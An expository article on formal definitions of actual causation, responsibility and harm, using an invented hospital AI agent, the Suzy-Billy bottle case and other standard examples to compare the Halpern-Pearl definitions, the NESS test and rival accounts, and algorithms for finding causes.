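# Formal definitions of actual causation, harm and responsibility for AI systems

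## What a causal model is and what it is asked to decide

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome that it brought about. In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a mathematical definition of it based on a structural causal model, which is a set of variables joined by equations that can be used to compute what would have happened if something had been different. Hana Chockler and Halpern extended the work to degrees of responsibility and blame in 2004. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern extended it to harm in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), with autonomous systems in mind.

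In an invented hospital, an AI agent works on the medication system. In case one, the agent orders ten times the intended dose of a heart drug. The pharmacy has the drug in stock, a nurse gives it, and the patient is injured. In case two, a doctor enters the same overdose. The agent reads every order and could raise an alert that would stop this one, but it doesn't, and the patient suffers the same injury.

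An investigator would want to know whether the agent caused the injury, and how responsible it is, given that a nurse, a pharmacy and perhaps a doctor also played a part. The investigator would also ask what the agent knew about the dose and the patient, whether the patient suffered harm and compared with what, and whether the agent caused the harm or allowed it. In everyday speech, someone causes an injury by starting the events that lead to it, as the agent in case one does when it orders the overdose. Someone allows an injury by not stopping events that somebody or something else started, as the agent in case two does when it lets a doctor's overdose through.

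Questions about cause, responsibility and blame can have different answers. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, described a doctor whose treatment kills a patient. The treatment is a cause of the death, and the doctor may be fully responsible for it. But if he had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure, he is perhaps not to blame. A court might care more about what he should have known than what he did know.

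Beckers and his co-authors argued that the arrival of autonomous systems makes exact definitions urgent. In one of their examples, a system is more accurate overall than human doctors at reading brain scans, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family points out that a human would probably have caught it. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy. The two sides agree on the facts but disagree about which outcomes the death should be compared with. Beckers and his co-authors also noted that the European Commission's proposal for its AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and that stakeholders had asked for a definition.

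### Variables, equations and context

Three variables are enough for case one. R is 1 if the drug is in stock and 0 if it is not. A is 1 if the agent orders the overdose and 0 if it does not. H is 1 if the patient suffers the injury and 0 otherwise. One equation connects them:

H = R AND A

The injury occurs exactly when the drug is in stock and the agent orders the overdose. Halpern advised reading the equals sign like an assignment in a programming language, where the right-hand side sets the left but not the reverse. If an antidote prevents the injury, H becomes 0, but A stays at 1 because the agent still placed the order. Halpern suggested that the asymmetry between cause and effect arguably comes from this one-way reading.

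R and A need values too, and those come from background variables, which the model takes as given (the technical word is exogenous). Let U_R stand for everything that determines whether the pharmacy has the drug, and U_A for everything that leads the agent to order or not, such as its instructions and the record it read. The full model is then:

- R = U_R
- A = U_A
- H = R AND A

R, A and H are the modelled, or endogenous, variables. A context is a choice of values for the background variables. In case one the context is U_R = 1 and U_A = 1, which gives R = 1, A = 1 and H = 1. The context determines these values because the model contains no loops, so one can solve the equations in order, starting with the background variables.

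In reality, an overdose does not always injure the patient. A modeller could represent this by writing probabilities into the equations, but Halpern preferred to keep them deterministic and add the variables the outcome depends on, such as V for the patient's vulnerability, with H = R AND A AND V. A modeller who does not care about the details can combine them in a single background variable. Uncertainty about the case then becomes uncertainty about the context, which the modeller expresses by assigning a probability to each possible context.

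The choice of variables matters because only modelled variables can be causes in Halpern's framework. In his example, if a model of a forest fire leaves oxygen out or puts it in the background, oxygen cannot count as a cause of the fire, though on Mount Everest one might well want it to. An investigator who intends to judge the agent's order must therefore make A a modelled variable. An investigator who moves the drug stock into the background has ruled out the pharmacy as a cause before doing any calculation.

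Halpern did not think there was always one right model. He saw this as an advantage of the approach, because it shifts disagreement to the proper question of which model better describes the world. It also poses a risk for investigators, since a vendor and a hospital can accept the same definition of causation, write different models of the same incident, and reach opposite verdicts.

### A counterfactual worked by hand

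Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving every other equation unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The gas is on high, somebody has pressed the igniter, and the meat comes out well done. If the equation for the flame is replaced with "flame = low", the meat comes out rare but the gas stays on high, because the change passes only from causes to effects. Randomised trials are meant to do the same thing physically, by using a coin flip to replace the usual reasons why a patient does or does not take a drug.

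One can use this tool to compute a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, one can compute whether the patient in case one would have escaped injury if the agent had not ordered the overdose.

1. Keep the context as it was: U_R = 1, U_A = 1.
2. Replace the equation A = U_A with A = 0.
3. Solve again: R = 1 and A = 0, so H = 1 AND 0 = 0.

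If A had been 0, the patient would have escaped injury. The standard notation for this is (M, u) ⊨ [A ← 0](H = 0), which means that in model M and context u, setting A to 0 makes H equal to 0.

Here the investigator knew the context from the start. Suppose instead that the logs are gone and only the injury (H = 1) is certain. Since H = R AND A, both R and A must have been 1, so the investigator can recover the context and calculate as before. When the evidence is consistent with several contexts, the investigator first updates the probability of each context on the evidence, then intervenes. The order matters because the observations come from the actual world, in which nobody intervened.

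Setting a variable differs from learning its value. If the agent checks the stock before ordering, so that A = R AND U_A, someone who learns that the agent ordered nothing might infer that the pharmacy had run out. Setting A to 0 doesn't support that inference, because R stays at 1.

"A = 0" is also ambiguous. It might mean that the agent orders the correct dose or that it orders nothing, and a patient who needs the drug could fare badly without it. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, raised the same problem about a woman who developed diabetes after three years on 80 mg a day of the cholesterol drug Lipitor. Her outcome could be compared with different imagined worlds, such as one where she took no Lipitor, one where she took 40 mg a day, or one where she took it for two years instead of three. In the hospital model, giving A three values (no order, correct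 dose, overdose) and stating which alternative is meant removes the ambiguity.

### From the counterfactual to a cause

The calculation above is the but-for test, under which an act is a cause of an injury if, but for the act, the injury would not have occurred. Halpern traced the idea to David Hume in 1748 and called it perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort law, the law of civil wrongs. The agent's order passes the test, and so does the pharmacy's drug stock, because setting R to 0 also gives H = 0. The test therefore counts both equally as causes and provides no way to divide responsibility between them. An omission can also pass. In case two, the injury would not have happened if the agent had raised an alert, and the same equation fits that case if R stands for the doctor's order and A for the agent's silence.

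Identifying what caused an outcome requires both a causal model and a criterion that takes account of what actually happened. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy throws a rock at a window and Billy does not. The window breaks if either of them throws, so the model contains an arrow from Billy to the window, but Billy's inaction did not cause the window to break. The simplest candidate for the criterion is the but-for test, though it fails when a backup would have produced the same outcome.

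### One patient and the average patient

Actual causation concerns what caused a particular event, whereas most scientists study general causal claims. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) contrasts the general statement "smoking causes lung cancer" with the claim that 30 years of smoking gave David his cancer last year. Philosophers call the general kind type causation and the particular kind token causation, while lawyers call them general and specific causation.

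The difference between general and specific causation decided the Lipitor litigation, in which more than three thousand women sued the manufacturer, Pfizer, over their diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes (general causation) and that it had caused theirs (specific causation). The court found general causation unproven for doses of 10, 20 and 40 mg but left the question open for 80 mg. It held that the two women whose cases the plaintiffs had picked out for closer attention could not establish specific causation, and Pfizer won. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) explain in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, part of the reference manual for American judges, that epidemiology addresses whether an agent can cause a disease, not whether it did so in a particular individual.

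Suppose the vendor shows that the agent has halved overdoses across ten thousand admissions. The hospital then has a good reason to keep using the agent, but it can't tell from that record whether this order injured this patient.

Data about injuries from overdoses are more relevant, but averages still cannot establish what caused a particular person's injury. Dawid and Musio explain that a forecast concerns an event we do not yet know about, whereas in a question such as "did Lipitor cause her diabetes?" we know that she took the drug and developed diabetes, but not whether the drug caused it. To find out, we would have to observe the same person both with and without the drug, which is impossible.

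The encyclopedia entry works this out for Ted, who was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. Among people like him, 11% of those exposed develop the disease, compared with 6% of those not exposed. Each person belongs to one of four types, depending on whether they would develop it with exposure and whether they would without. The table shows two ways of dividing 100 people among these types.

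| Type | Develops cancer | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomed | either way | 6 | 0 |
| Sensitive | only if exposed | 5 | 11 |
| Reverse | only if not exposed | 0 | 6 |
| Immune | never | 89 | 83 |

Both populations produce 11 cancers if everybody is exposed and 6 if nobody is, so no study of average outcomes, however large, can tell them apart. Ted has cancer after exposure, so he is either doomed or sensitive, and asbestos made the difference only if he is sensitive. He is sensitive with probability 5/11 (about 0.45) in population 1 and with probability 1 in population 2.

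Dawid and Musio give the general bounds. Write p₁ for the rate of the outcome among the exposed and p₀ for the rate among the unexposed. If the person resembles the people in the data, and the fact of exposure carries no information about how that person would respond to it, then the probability that exposure made the difference lies between

max(0, 1 − p₀/p₁) and min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁).

When exposure more than doubles the risk, the lower bound on the probability that it made the difference exceeds one half, which may satisfy a civil court's standard of "more probable than not". A smaller risk ratio does not show that this probability is below one half. Ted's risk ratio is only about 1.8, but the probability that asbestos made the difference could still be as high as 1.

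Combining trial data with records of people's own choices can sometimes settle whether a drug caused a particular death. Jin Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), imagined a lawsuit over a man who died after choosing to take a drug. The evidence includes a trial, in which the drug raised the death rate only slightly, and records of patients who decided for themselves whether to take it. In the invented figures, the death rate in the trial's untreated arm equals the share of all self-deciding patients who declined the drug and died. This equality, which need not hold in other data, means that everyone who would have died without the drug was among those who declined it, so those who chose the drug and died would have lived without it.

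Otherwise the answer has to come from a model of the case itself. In *From Type to Token*, Delbianco, Tohmé and Bodanza (2026) criticize researchers for mostly using structural causal models to estimate averages over populations, but they accept that fixing the background variables gives the effect for a single individual. In case one that effect is 1, because the patient is injured with the order and not without it. This certainty comes from the equation H = R AND A, which rules out a doomed patient, meaning one who would have been injured even without the overdose. The verdict against the agent is therefore only as good as the evidence that this patient was not doomed.

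Dawid and Musio doubt that anyone can usually supply such a model, since the background would have to include everything else that determines the outcome. They also call the choice of what to carry over into the imagined world "a matter of imagination rather than science". Rosenberg and Glymour's *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name, describes theories of actual causation as guides for circumstances where "almost everything else is known". A hospital with good records knows nearly that much about the order and the stock, but far less about the patient's heart, for which the investigator needs blood levels, the timing of the injury and the patient's condition beforehand.

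## Testing whether an action caused an outcome

Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it. Billy's stone would have shattered it a moment later if hers had not. Most people would say that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter and that Billy's didn't. Under the but-for test, neither throw is a cause, because the bottle would have shattered even if only one of them had thrown.

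Philosophers call this preemption, meaning that one event causes an outcome that a backup would otherwise have caused. Suppose that in case one a doctor has mistakenly entered the same overdose, but the agent's order reaches the pharmacy a minute earlier, and the pharmacy's software cancels the doctor's order as a duplicate. The agent's vendor could truthfully tell the investigator that the patient would have suffered the same injury without the agent. Using only the but-for test, the investigator would have to conclude that neither order caused the injury.

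### The three conditions

Halpern and Pearl kept the but-for question but let the investigator ask it while holding some facts of the case fixed. Their test has three versions. The simplest is the modified definition, which Halpern published in 2015 in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. It starts from a model M, a context u, an outcome φ and a candidate cause X = x, where X can be one variable or several. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

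- AC1: X = x and φ both happened.
- AC2: There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′ for X, such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ while W stayed at w. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

AC1 excludes events that never occurred. If the doctor only thought about entering an order, the order can't have caused anything. AC3 excludes causes with irrelevant parts. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

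AC2, the main condition, excludes an event if changing it would have made no difference to the outcome, whichever actual facts the investigator holds fixed. When W is empty, nothing is held fixed and AC2 is the but-for test, so any single event that passes the but-for test is also a cause under the modified definition. Halpern called the variables held fixed and the alternative value together a witness, and anyone who claims that an action was a cause should be able to name one.

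In practice the investigator does the following:

1. Solve the equations to find the actual value of every variable, and check that the candidate and the outcome both occurred.
2. Choose an alternative value for the candidate and a set of other variables to freeze at their actual values.
3. Solve the equations again. If the outcome disappears, the candidate meets AC2. If it doesn't, go back to step 2 and try another choice until none are left.
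4. If the candidate combines several events, run the same test on every smaller combination. If one of them passes, the original candidate was too large.

### The two stones worked in full

The model needs five variables. ST and BT are 1 if Suzy and Billy throw. SH is 1 if Suzy's stone hits the bottle, BH is 1 if Billy's stone hits the bottle while it is still intact, and BS is 1 if the bottle shatters. The context makes both children throw, so ST = 1 and BT = 1. The other equations are:

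- SH = ST
- BH = BT AND NOT SH
- BS = SH OR BH

Under the equation for BH, Billy's stone can hit the bottle only if Suzy's has not already shattered it. The table gives the solution for what actually happened and for three imagined changes.

| Situation | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, nothing frozen | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
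| Suzy does not throw, BH frozen at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row shows why Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. In the third row, BH stays at 0 because Billy's stone did not in fact hit the bottle, and the bottle survives. Suzy's throw therefore meets AC2, with BH = 0 and ST = 0 as the witness. Her stone's hit, SH = 1, is a cause by the same reasoning.

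Billy's throw isn't a cause because it has no witness. If he doesn't throw, the bottle survives only if SH is 0, but the investigator may hold SH fixed only at its actual value, 1. The two throws together aren't a cause either, because Suzy's throw passes the test by itself, so the pair fails AC3.

The third row describes an odd world in which Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle but doesn't hit it. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, admit that freezing variables can look ad hoc at first, but defend it with the example of a loan decision. An applicant's gender affects the decision through her salary and through how reliable the lender thinks she is. Somebody who regards salary as a legitimate consideration and perceived reliability as an illegitimate one may want to know the effect of gender through salary alone. To find it, they hold perceived reliability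 at its actual value and change the gender. Freezing BH likewise excludes the effect that Suzy's throw has through Billy's stone and leaves only its effect through her own.

The hospital case with two orders has the same equations as the stone-throwing case. The agent's order replaces Suzy's throw, the doctor's order replaces Billy's, and the variables for whose stone hits become variables for whose order the pharmacy filled. Of the two orders, only the agent's is a cause of the injury.

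One could object that the equation for BH is circular, since it stipulates that Suzy's stone arrives first. Halpern replied that the modeller can instead let the context determine who hits first, or use a separate variable for the state of the bottle at each moment, neither of which changes the verdict.

### How the choice of variables changes the verdict

Suppose the modeller leaves out SH and BH and writes only BS = ST OR BT. This equation is correct, since the bottle shatters exactly when at least one child throws, but it gives Suzy and Billy identical roles. If Suzy doesn't throw and the investigator freezes BT at 1, the bottle still shatters, and the same holds with the names reversed. The bottle stays intact only if neither child throws. Under the modified definition, the cause is therefore the pair ST = 1 and BT = 1, and each throw is what Halpern called part of a cause. Billy's throw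 is part of a cause in this model but not in the larger one, although the event is the same.

The symmetrical verdict is sometimes right. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest and an arsonist drops a lit match there, and either would have been enough to burn it down. With FF for the forest fire, L for lightning and MD for the dropped match, the equation is FF = L OR MD. Neither event preempts the other, and under the modified definition the pair is the cause and each event is part of it. If the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, the equation becomes FF = L AND MD. Each event is then a but-for cause and counts as a cause by itself. The earlier versions of the test don't distinguish these two situations, because they count the lightning and the match each as a cause in both.

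The verdict on the forest fire is also sensitive to extra variables. Halpern considered a model with one addition, a variable B for a fire that the match starts without lightning:

- B = MD AND NOT L
- FF = L OR B

The forest burns for the same combinations of lightning and match in this model as in the original, but the two models give different results about the arsonist's role. When both lightning and match are present, B is 0. If the investigator freezes B at 0 and removes the lightning, there is no fire, so the lightning is a cause. Removing the match changes nothing, because L is still 1, so the match is neither a cause nor part of one. If the modeller adds separate variables for a fire from lightning alone, from the match alone and from both together, the lightning and the match each become full causes.

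Halpern defended these differences on the grounds that modellers add a variable for a mechanism to express that the mechanism matters. But the arsonist's lawyer could propose the model with B in it, and no experiment on which combinations of lightning and match burn a forest would refute it. The lawyer would need evidence that lightning prevented the match from starting the fire. Evidence of that kind is available in the bottle case, where somebody could have filmed which stone hit, and in the hospital case, where the pharmacy logs which order it filled. An investigator who adds a variable for a mechanism should be able to say what record or observation would reveal the variable's value.

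### The three versions and the cases that prompted them

The original 2001 definition allowed the investigator to set other variables to values they never had. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, the investigator could suppose that Billy didn't throw, so that whether the bottle shatters depends on Suzy's throw. But supposing that Suzy didn't throw would make Billy's throw a cause in the same way, so Halpern and Pearl added a second clause to AC2. With the candidate at its actual value and the imagined changes in place, the outcome must still occur, even if the investigator restores any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this clause because, if Suzy doesn't throw and Billy does, restoring BH to its actual value of 0 leaves the bottle whole.

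In 2003 Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case that the 2001 definition gets wrong. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun, so the equation for the death is D = (A AND B) OR C. In fact, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots the prisoner dead. A's loading should not count as a cause of the death, because nobody fired that gun. But the definition counts it as one, because the investigator may suppose that B shoots and C doesn't, and then the prisoner dies only if A loads the gun.

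The updated definition of 2005 fixed this problem by requiring the outcome to occur even if the investigator makes only some of the imagined changes. If the investigator removes C's shot but B still does not shoot, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so A's action does not count as a cause of the death.

Several more counterexamples led to the 2015 version. In one, from Brad Weslake, a lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and it lights when at least two of them match. The first switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1, so the lamp is on because those two match. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions the first switch is also a cause, because the investigator may suppose that the second is at 1 too.

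Jonathan Livengood found a similar problem with elections. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, the people who voted for B are not causes of A's victory under either earlier definition. But if a third candidate, C, stands and gets no votes, B's voters become causes. The investigator can imagine that eight of A's supporters had voted for C, which would leave A with 9 votes, B with 2 and C with 8. If one of B's supporters had then also switched to C, A and C would have tied.

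Halpern's 2015 revision allows imagined values only for the variables in the candidate cause. All other variables either follow their equations or are held at their actual values. Under this rule, the gun loader, the first switch and B's supporters no longer count as causes. The rule also makes the extra clause of AC2 unnecessary, because restoring variables to their actual values has no effect if they never changed.

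Halpern proved that if an event is part of a cause under the modified (2015) definition, then it is a cause under both the original and the updated definitions. The forest fire shows roughly why. Under the modified definition, the lightning and the match together form a cause. Under the older definitions, the investigator may imagine that the match was never dropped, and then the fire depends on the lightning alone. But an action can be a cause under the older definitions without being part of one under the modified definition, as the first switch on Weslake's lamp shows.

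The 2015 version does not get every case right by itself. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, and an assassin then adds poison only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the man dies, so all three versions count the antidote as a cause of his survival. Halpern dealt with this by also ranking situations by how normal they are, which rules out the imagined situation in which the assassin poisons coffee that has no antidote.

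### The legal test for several sufficient causes

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a different way to fix the but-for test in the 1980s. Under his NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, an event is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the outcome. Halpern thought this was perhaps the closest work to his own in the legal literature.

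In the forest fire, lightning, dry wood and oxygen form a sufficient set. Dry wood and oxygen alone are not enough, so the lightning is a cause. The same reasoning makes the match a cause. The but-for test requires that the outcome could not have happened without the event, while the NESS test requires only that the event be necessary for the sufficiency of one set. The lightning therefore doesn't stop the arsonist's match from counting as a cause. Under Halpern's modified definition, the match is only part of a cause, but he noted that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his sense. A court that accepted this reading would reach the same result under Halpern's definition as under the NESS test.

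Preemption is harder for the NESS test, because the verdict depends on what "sufficient" means. Billy's accurate throw at a bottle looks sufficient to break it, which would make his throw a cause. To exclude his throw, we have to count a throw as sufficient only if the stone reaches an intact bottle, and Billy's stone didn't. So the NESS test needs the same information that the variables SH and BH supply. Halpern complained that definitions in ordinary language leave people to work out what counts as a sufficient condition, or as part of one. Someone building a structural model at least has to write the answer down.

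A pollution case shows that "part" can be just as unclear. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river and company B dumps 60. The fish die, and 80 kilograms would have been enough to kill them. Under the modified definition, only A is a cause, because A's discharge was enough to kill the fish on its own and B's was not. Under the NESS test, whether B is also a cause depends on whether part of A's discharge, say 25 kilograms, can count as a separate condition. If it can, those 25 kilograms and B's 60 form a sufficient set in which B's share is necessary. Halpern acknowledged that the law would typically treat B as a contributing cause, and suggested handling such cases with degrees of responsibility and blame.

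### Rival definitions

Some rivals to Halpern's definition also use structural equations. In 2001, Christopher Hitchcock proposed picking one causal path from the candidate to the outcome, freezing everything off that path at its actual value, and then applying the but-for test. A counterexample in Halpern's 2015 paper can be applied to the hospital. Suppose the agent's order starts two pumps, and either pump delivers enough of the drug to injure the patient. Neither pump would have started without the order, so the order is a but-for cause. But testing the path through the first pump requires freezing the second as running, so the patient is injured with or without the order. The same happens on the other path, so the order is not a cause under Hitchcock's definition. The modified definition counts the order as a cause because it permits freezing but doesn't require it.

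The philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Günther proposed a more distant alternative in 2025, which they call factual difference-making. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers, 2026) restates and criticises it. One starts by removing facts from the description of the case, rather than by imagining that the candidate cause was absent. One removes facts until the description leaves open whether the candidate and the outcome occurred, while keeping as many other facts as possible. Then one adds the candidate back and checks whether the outcome follows from the equations. A fact that lies neither upstream nor downstream of the candidate may be removed only if it is "deviant", which means roughly that it is less normal or less proper than its opposite. By default, events are deviant and the absence of events is not.

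The accounts disagree about a variation on the bottle case in which both stones hit at the same moment. Leaving open whether the bottle shattered requires removing both Suzy's throw and Billy's. Andreas and Günther permit this because a throw is an event and therefore deviant by default. The shattering follows when either throw is added back, so each throw is a cause by itself.

| Definition | Cause of the shattering when both stones hit together |
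|---|---|
| But-for test | neither throw |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | each throw |
| Halpern, 2015 | the two throws as a pair, each a part |
| NESS test | each throw |
| Andreas and Günther, 2025 | each throw |

All of these definitions except the but-for test implicate the same two children. They differ on whether each child's throw is a cause or only part of one. This difference is mostly one of terminology if an investigator wants to know who was involved.

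Beckers first disputes the claim that factual difference-making is a new kind of account. Andreas and Günther have published seven definitions in seven papers, which they sort into three competing families. Counterfactual accounts define causation by what would have happened without the cause. Regularity accounts require the cause to belong to a minimal set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Factual difference-making is supposed to be the third family, but Beckers proves that the 2025 definition is equivalent to one that Andreas and Günther presented in 2024 as a regularity account, and to a counterfactual definition.

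The second proof relies on the 2025 definition's requirement that the outcome follow from the remaining facts once the candidate cause is added. If the outcome also followed when the candidate was supposed absent, it would follow from the remaining facts alone. So requiring that those facts leave the outcome open amounts to requiring that the outcome not follow from the candidate's absence, which is a counterfactual condition. Beckers accepts that two definitions with identical verdicts might still explain causation differently. But Andreas and Günther argue for factual accounts on the basis of verdicts, and a counterfactual definition gives all the same verdicts as theirs. Beckers had earlier found a counterfactual condition in the NESS test too.

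His second criticism matters more to anyone who has to judge actual cases. It concerns two standard stories. In one, a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. In the other, a railway engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, but the tracks rejoin and the train arrives just as it would have anyway. Most people think the trainee caused the death but the engineer did not cause the arrival. Andreas and Günther at first distinguished the two cases by the structure of their equations. Their recent definitions rely on deviance instead, and allow the supervisor's intention to be removed from the facts because it violates a moral norm.

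Beckers then moves the first story to an emergency room. A trainee surgeon removes a bullet and saves the patient, while a supervisor stands ready to operate if she loses her nerve. The equations are the same as for the assassins, but this supervisor's intention is proper, so we may not remove it. The 2025 account therefore implies that the trainee's operation did not cause the patient's survival. Under Halpern's modified definition it did, because the patient dies if the trainee does not operate and we hold fixed the fact that the supervisor did not operate either. Halpern's verdict is more believable, because on the other account an AI agent that acts correctly while a competent human stands by would never count as a cause of the good result.

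The railway switch is also awkward for Halpern. If the model has one variable for which track the train takes, flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival. But it is a cause if the model has separate variables for the train being on the left track and on the right. The investigator can freeze "left" at 0 and undo the switch, which leaves the train on neither track, so it never arrives. Halpern excluded this case on the grounds that such a world is too abnormal. Both sides therefore rely on a judgement about what is normal or proper.

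Beckers concludes that intuitions can't serve as fixed data for choosing between definitions when their own proponents have revised them. He also points out that people disagree about the right verdict for many of the standard examples. This weakens Halpern's position too, because he defended the 2015 definition largely by arguing that it handled those examples better than the earlier definitions did.

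In his late work with Rafael Pass, Halpern tried to separate the idea behind his definition from causal models. Under their definition, A is a cause of B if both are true, if for some true statement C, B would have been false had A been false and C still true, and if A meets a minimality condition. In the bottle case, C is the statement that Billy's stone did not hit. When the only statements allowed are single events and conjunctions of them, the new definition gives the same results as the 2015 one.

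With a richer language, this definition can also handle claims that the 2015 definition cannot express. These include causes of the form "Suzy threw or Billy threw" and claims about beliefs, such as that Alice would take a vaccine if she believed it worked. The definition also permits backtracking, which means revising earlier events as well as later ones when imagining a change. In a causal model, setting the agent's order to 0 leaves its instructions unchanged. Someone who backtracks might reason that if the agent had not placed the order, its instructions must have been different.

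The new definition works with any framework that can evaluate counterfactuals, so its verdicts depend on the chosen framework and language. This fits the pluralist view that no single definition is the right one. Halpern came close to that view in 2015, when he wrote that he knew of no convincing way to argue that a definition is right, and that the best one can hope for is to show that it is useful. An investigator can name the definition used and check whether the verdict is the same under the others. For the hospital's two orders, if the model includes variables for whose order the pharmacy filled, all three Halpern-Pearl versions agree that the agent's order was a cause and the doctor's was not.

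### Finding the causes by computer

The bottle example has few enough variables to check by hand. In a larger model, each variable upstream of the outcome can be part of the candidate cause, frozen, or left to follow its equation, so 15 such variables allow more than 14 million combinations.

Halpern proved that checking a candidate under the modified definition is DP-complete, a classification of how hard the problem is for computers. Naming a witness proves that a candidate meets AC2, and anyone can check the proof by solving the equations once. Problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to check belong to the class NP. Naming a smaller combination that passes proves that a candidate fails AC3. Problems whose "no" answers have such proofs belong to the class co-NP.

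A DP problem combines one question of each kind. For example, to decide whether the largest group of mutual friends at a party has exactly ten members, one must find a group of ten and show that there is no larger one. A "complete" problem is as hard as any in its class, and nobody knows a method that solves all such problems quickly. If the candidate is a single event, AC3 holds automatically and the problem is NP-complete. The 2001 and 2005 definitions are even harder to apply, because the extra clause of AC2 requires checking so many combinations that even a correct witness takes a long time to confirm.

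These results describe the worst case, and many practical models are easier. Until recently, though, the available programs were limited. Ibrahim and Pretschner's 2020 method finds one smallest cause, and only in models whose variables are all true or false. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) aims to find all the causes in a wider range of models. Its basic method is a beam search, which tries small changes first, keeps a fixed number of the most promising ones, extends those, and repeats. The search can use a simulator or experiments on a real system instead of the model's equations, as long as they show whether the outcome still occurs after a given change. But the user has to supply a formula for how promising a change is, and the paper gives no general method for writing one.

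Their second method, Iterative Sub-Instance (ISI), uses the causal graph, which records which variables depend directly on which others. It starts with the direct causes of the outcome and moves upstream. In the bottle example, it examines SH and BH and finds that Suzy's hit is a cause if BH is held at 0. It then moves back from her hit to her throw and, with BH still held at 0, finds that the throw is also a cause. Reyd and his co-authors prove that the exact form of ISI finds every cause under the modified definition, and that only causes remain once non-minimal results are discarded.

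ISI and the plain beam search were both tested on a model in which several attackers try to obtain a computer's master key. The model has eleven variables for each attacker and three for the system, or 113 with ten attackers. At that size, ISI found the complete set of causes in an average of 1.23 seconds, using about 60,000 evaluations of the model. Across the models in this family, it needed between 56% and 99% fewer evaluations than the plain beam search. However, the family suits ISI because every cause involves only one or two attackers and the graph always has the same shape. The plain beam search did better on small random models in which every cause was a single event.

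*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents TrAC, an algorithm that starts from the outcome that did not happen. In the bottle example, it takes "the bottle is intact" and works backward through the equations to list every combination of values compatible with it. To check whether a candidate meets AC2, TrAC looks for a listed combination that matches the actual context and the frozen values, so it doesn't have to try the candidate's alternative values one at a time.

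Woydt and his co-authors ran TrAC on 390 random models with 3 to 15 true-or-false variables. It completed them all on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, and was typically more than ten times as fast as a brute-force search. With 16 variables it ran out of memory. Each additional variable doubles the number of combinations to store, so doubling the memory makes room for only about one more variable.

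The researchers describe TrAC as the first algorithm that provably finds all the actual causes in a model. Their claim to be first is doubtful because Reyd and colleagues prove the same guarantee for exact ISI in a fuller version of the workshop paper that the researchers compare TrAC with. TrAC needs every equation in the model, whereas ISI can work with the causal graph and a simulator.

A simulator is probably the more realistic option for an AI agent, since an investigator can replay an incident with one action changed but can't write down equations for the agent's behaviour. The replays may differ, so the investigator can't tell from a single run whether a change prevents the outcome. Reyd and his co-authors have a third method for such systems, which repeats a test many times only when the result is close. In their experiments, it needed up to 37% fewer evaluations than repeating every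 test a fixed number of times, with little loss of accuracy.

In a test on 300 random models with 5 to 10 variables, exact ISI with the correct causal graph found all the causes and no false ones every time. Adding false connections to the graph slowed it down but didn't change its answers. With up to one true connection per variable removed, it got the complete set of causes right in only 40% of the models, and with up to two removed, in 14%. An investigator who is unsure whether one part of a system influenced another should therefore include the connection.

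## Omissions and the need for a standard of normal behaviour

In case two, the agent fails to raise an alert about a doctor's overdose. A structural causal model can represent this omission because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a variable's values can stand for an event occurring or not occurring. The causation test then applies to the omission as it does to any other candidate cause.

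The trouble is that too many omissions pass. Suppose a homeowner goes on holiday in hot, dry weather, the gardener she pays to water her flowers doesn't come, and the flowers die. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, discuss a version of this story with a neighbour instead of a gardener. Let D be 1 if the flowers die, HOT be 1 if the weather is hot, G be 1 if the gardener waters them, and S₁, S₂ and so on be 1 if the first stranger, the second stranger and so on water them:

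D = HOT AND NOT G AND NOT S₁ AND NOT S₂ …

If G had been 1, the flowers would have lived, so the gardener's failure to water them is a but-for cause of their death. But they would also have lived if S₁ or S₂ had been 1, so the same test makes a cause of the failure of everyone in town who could have watered them.

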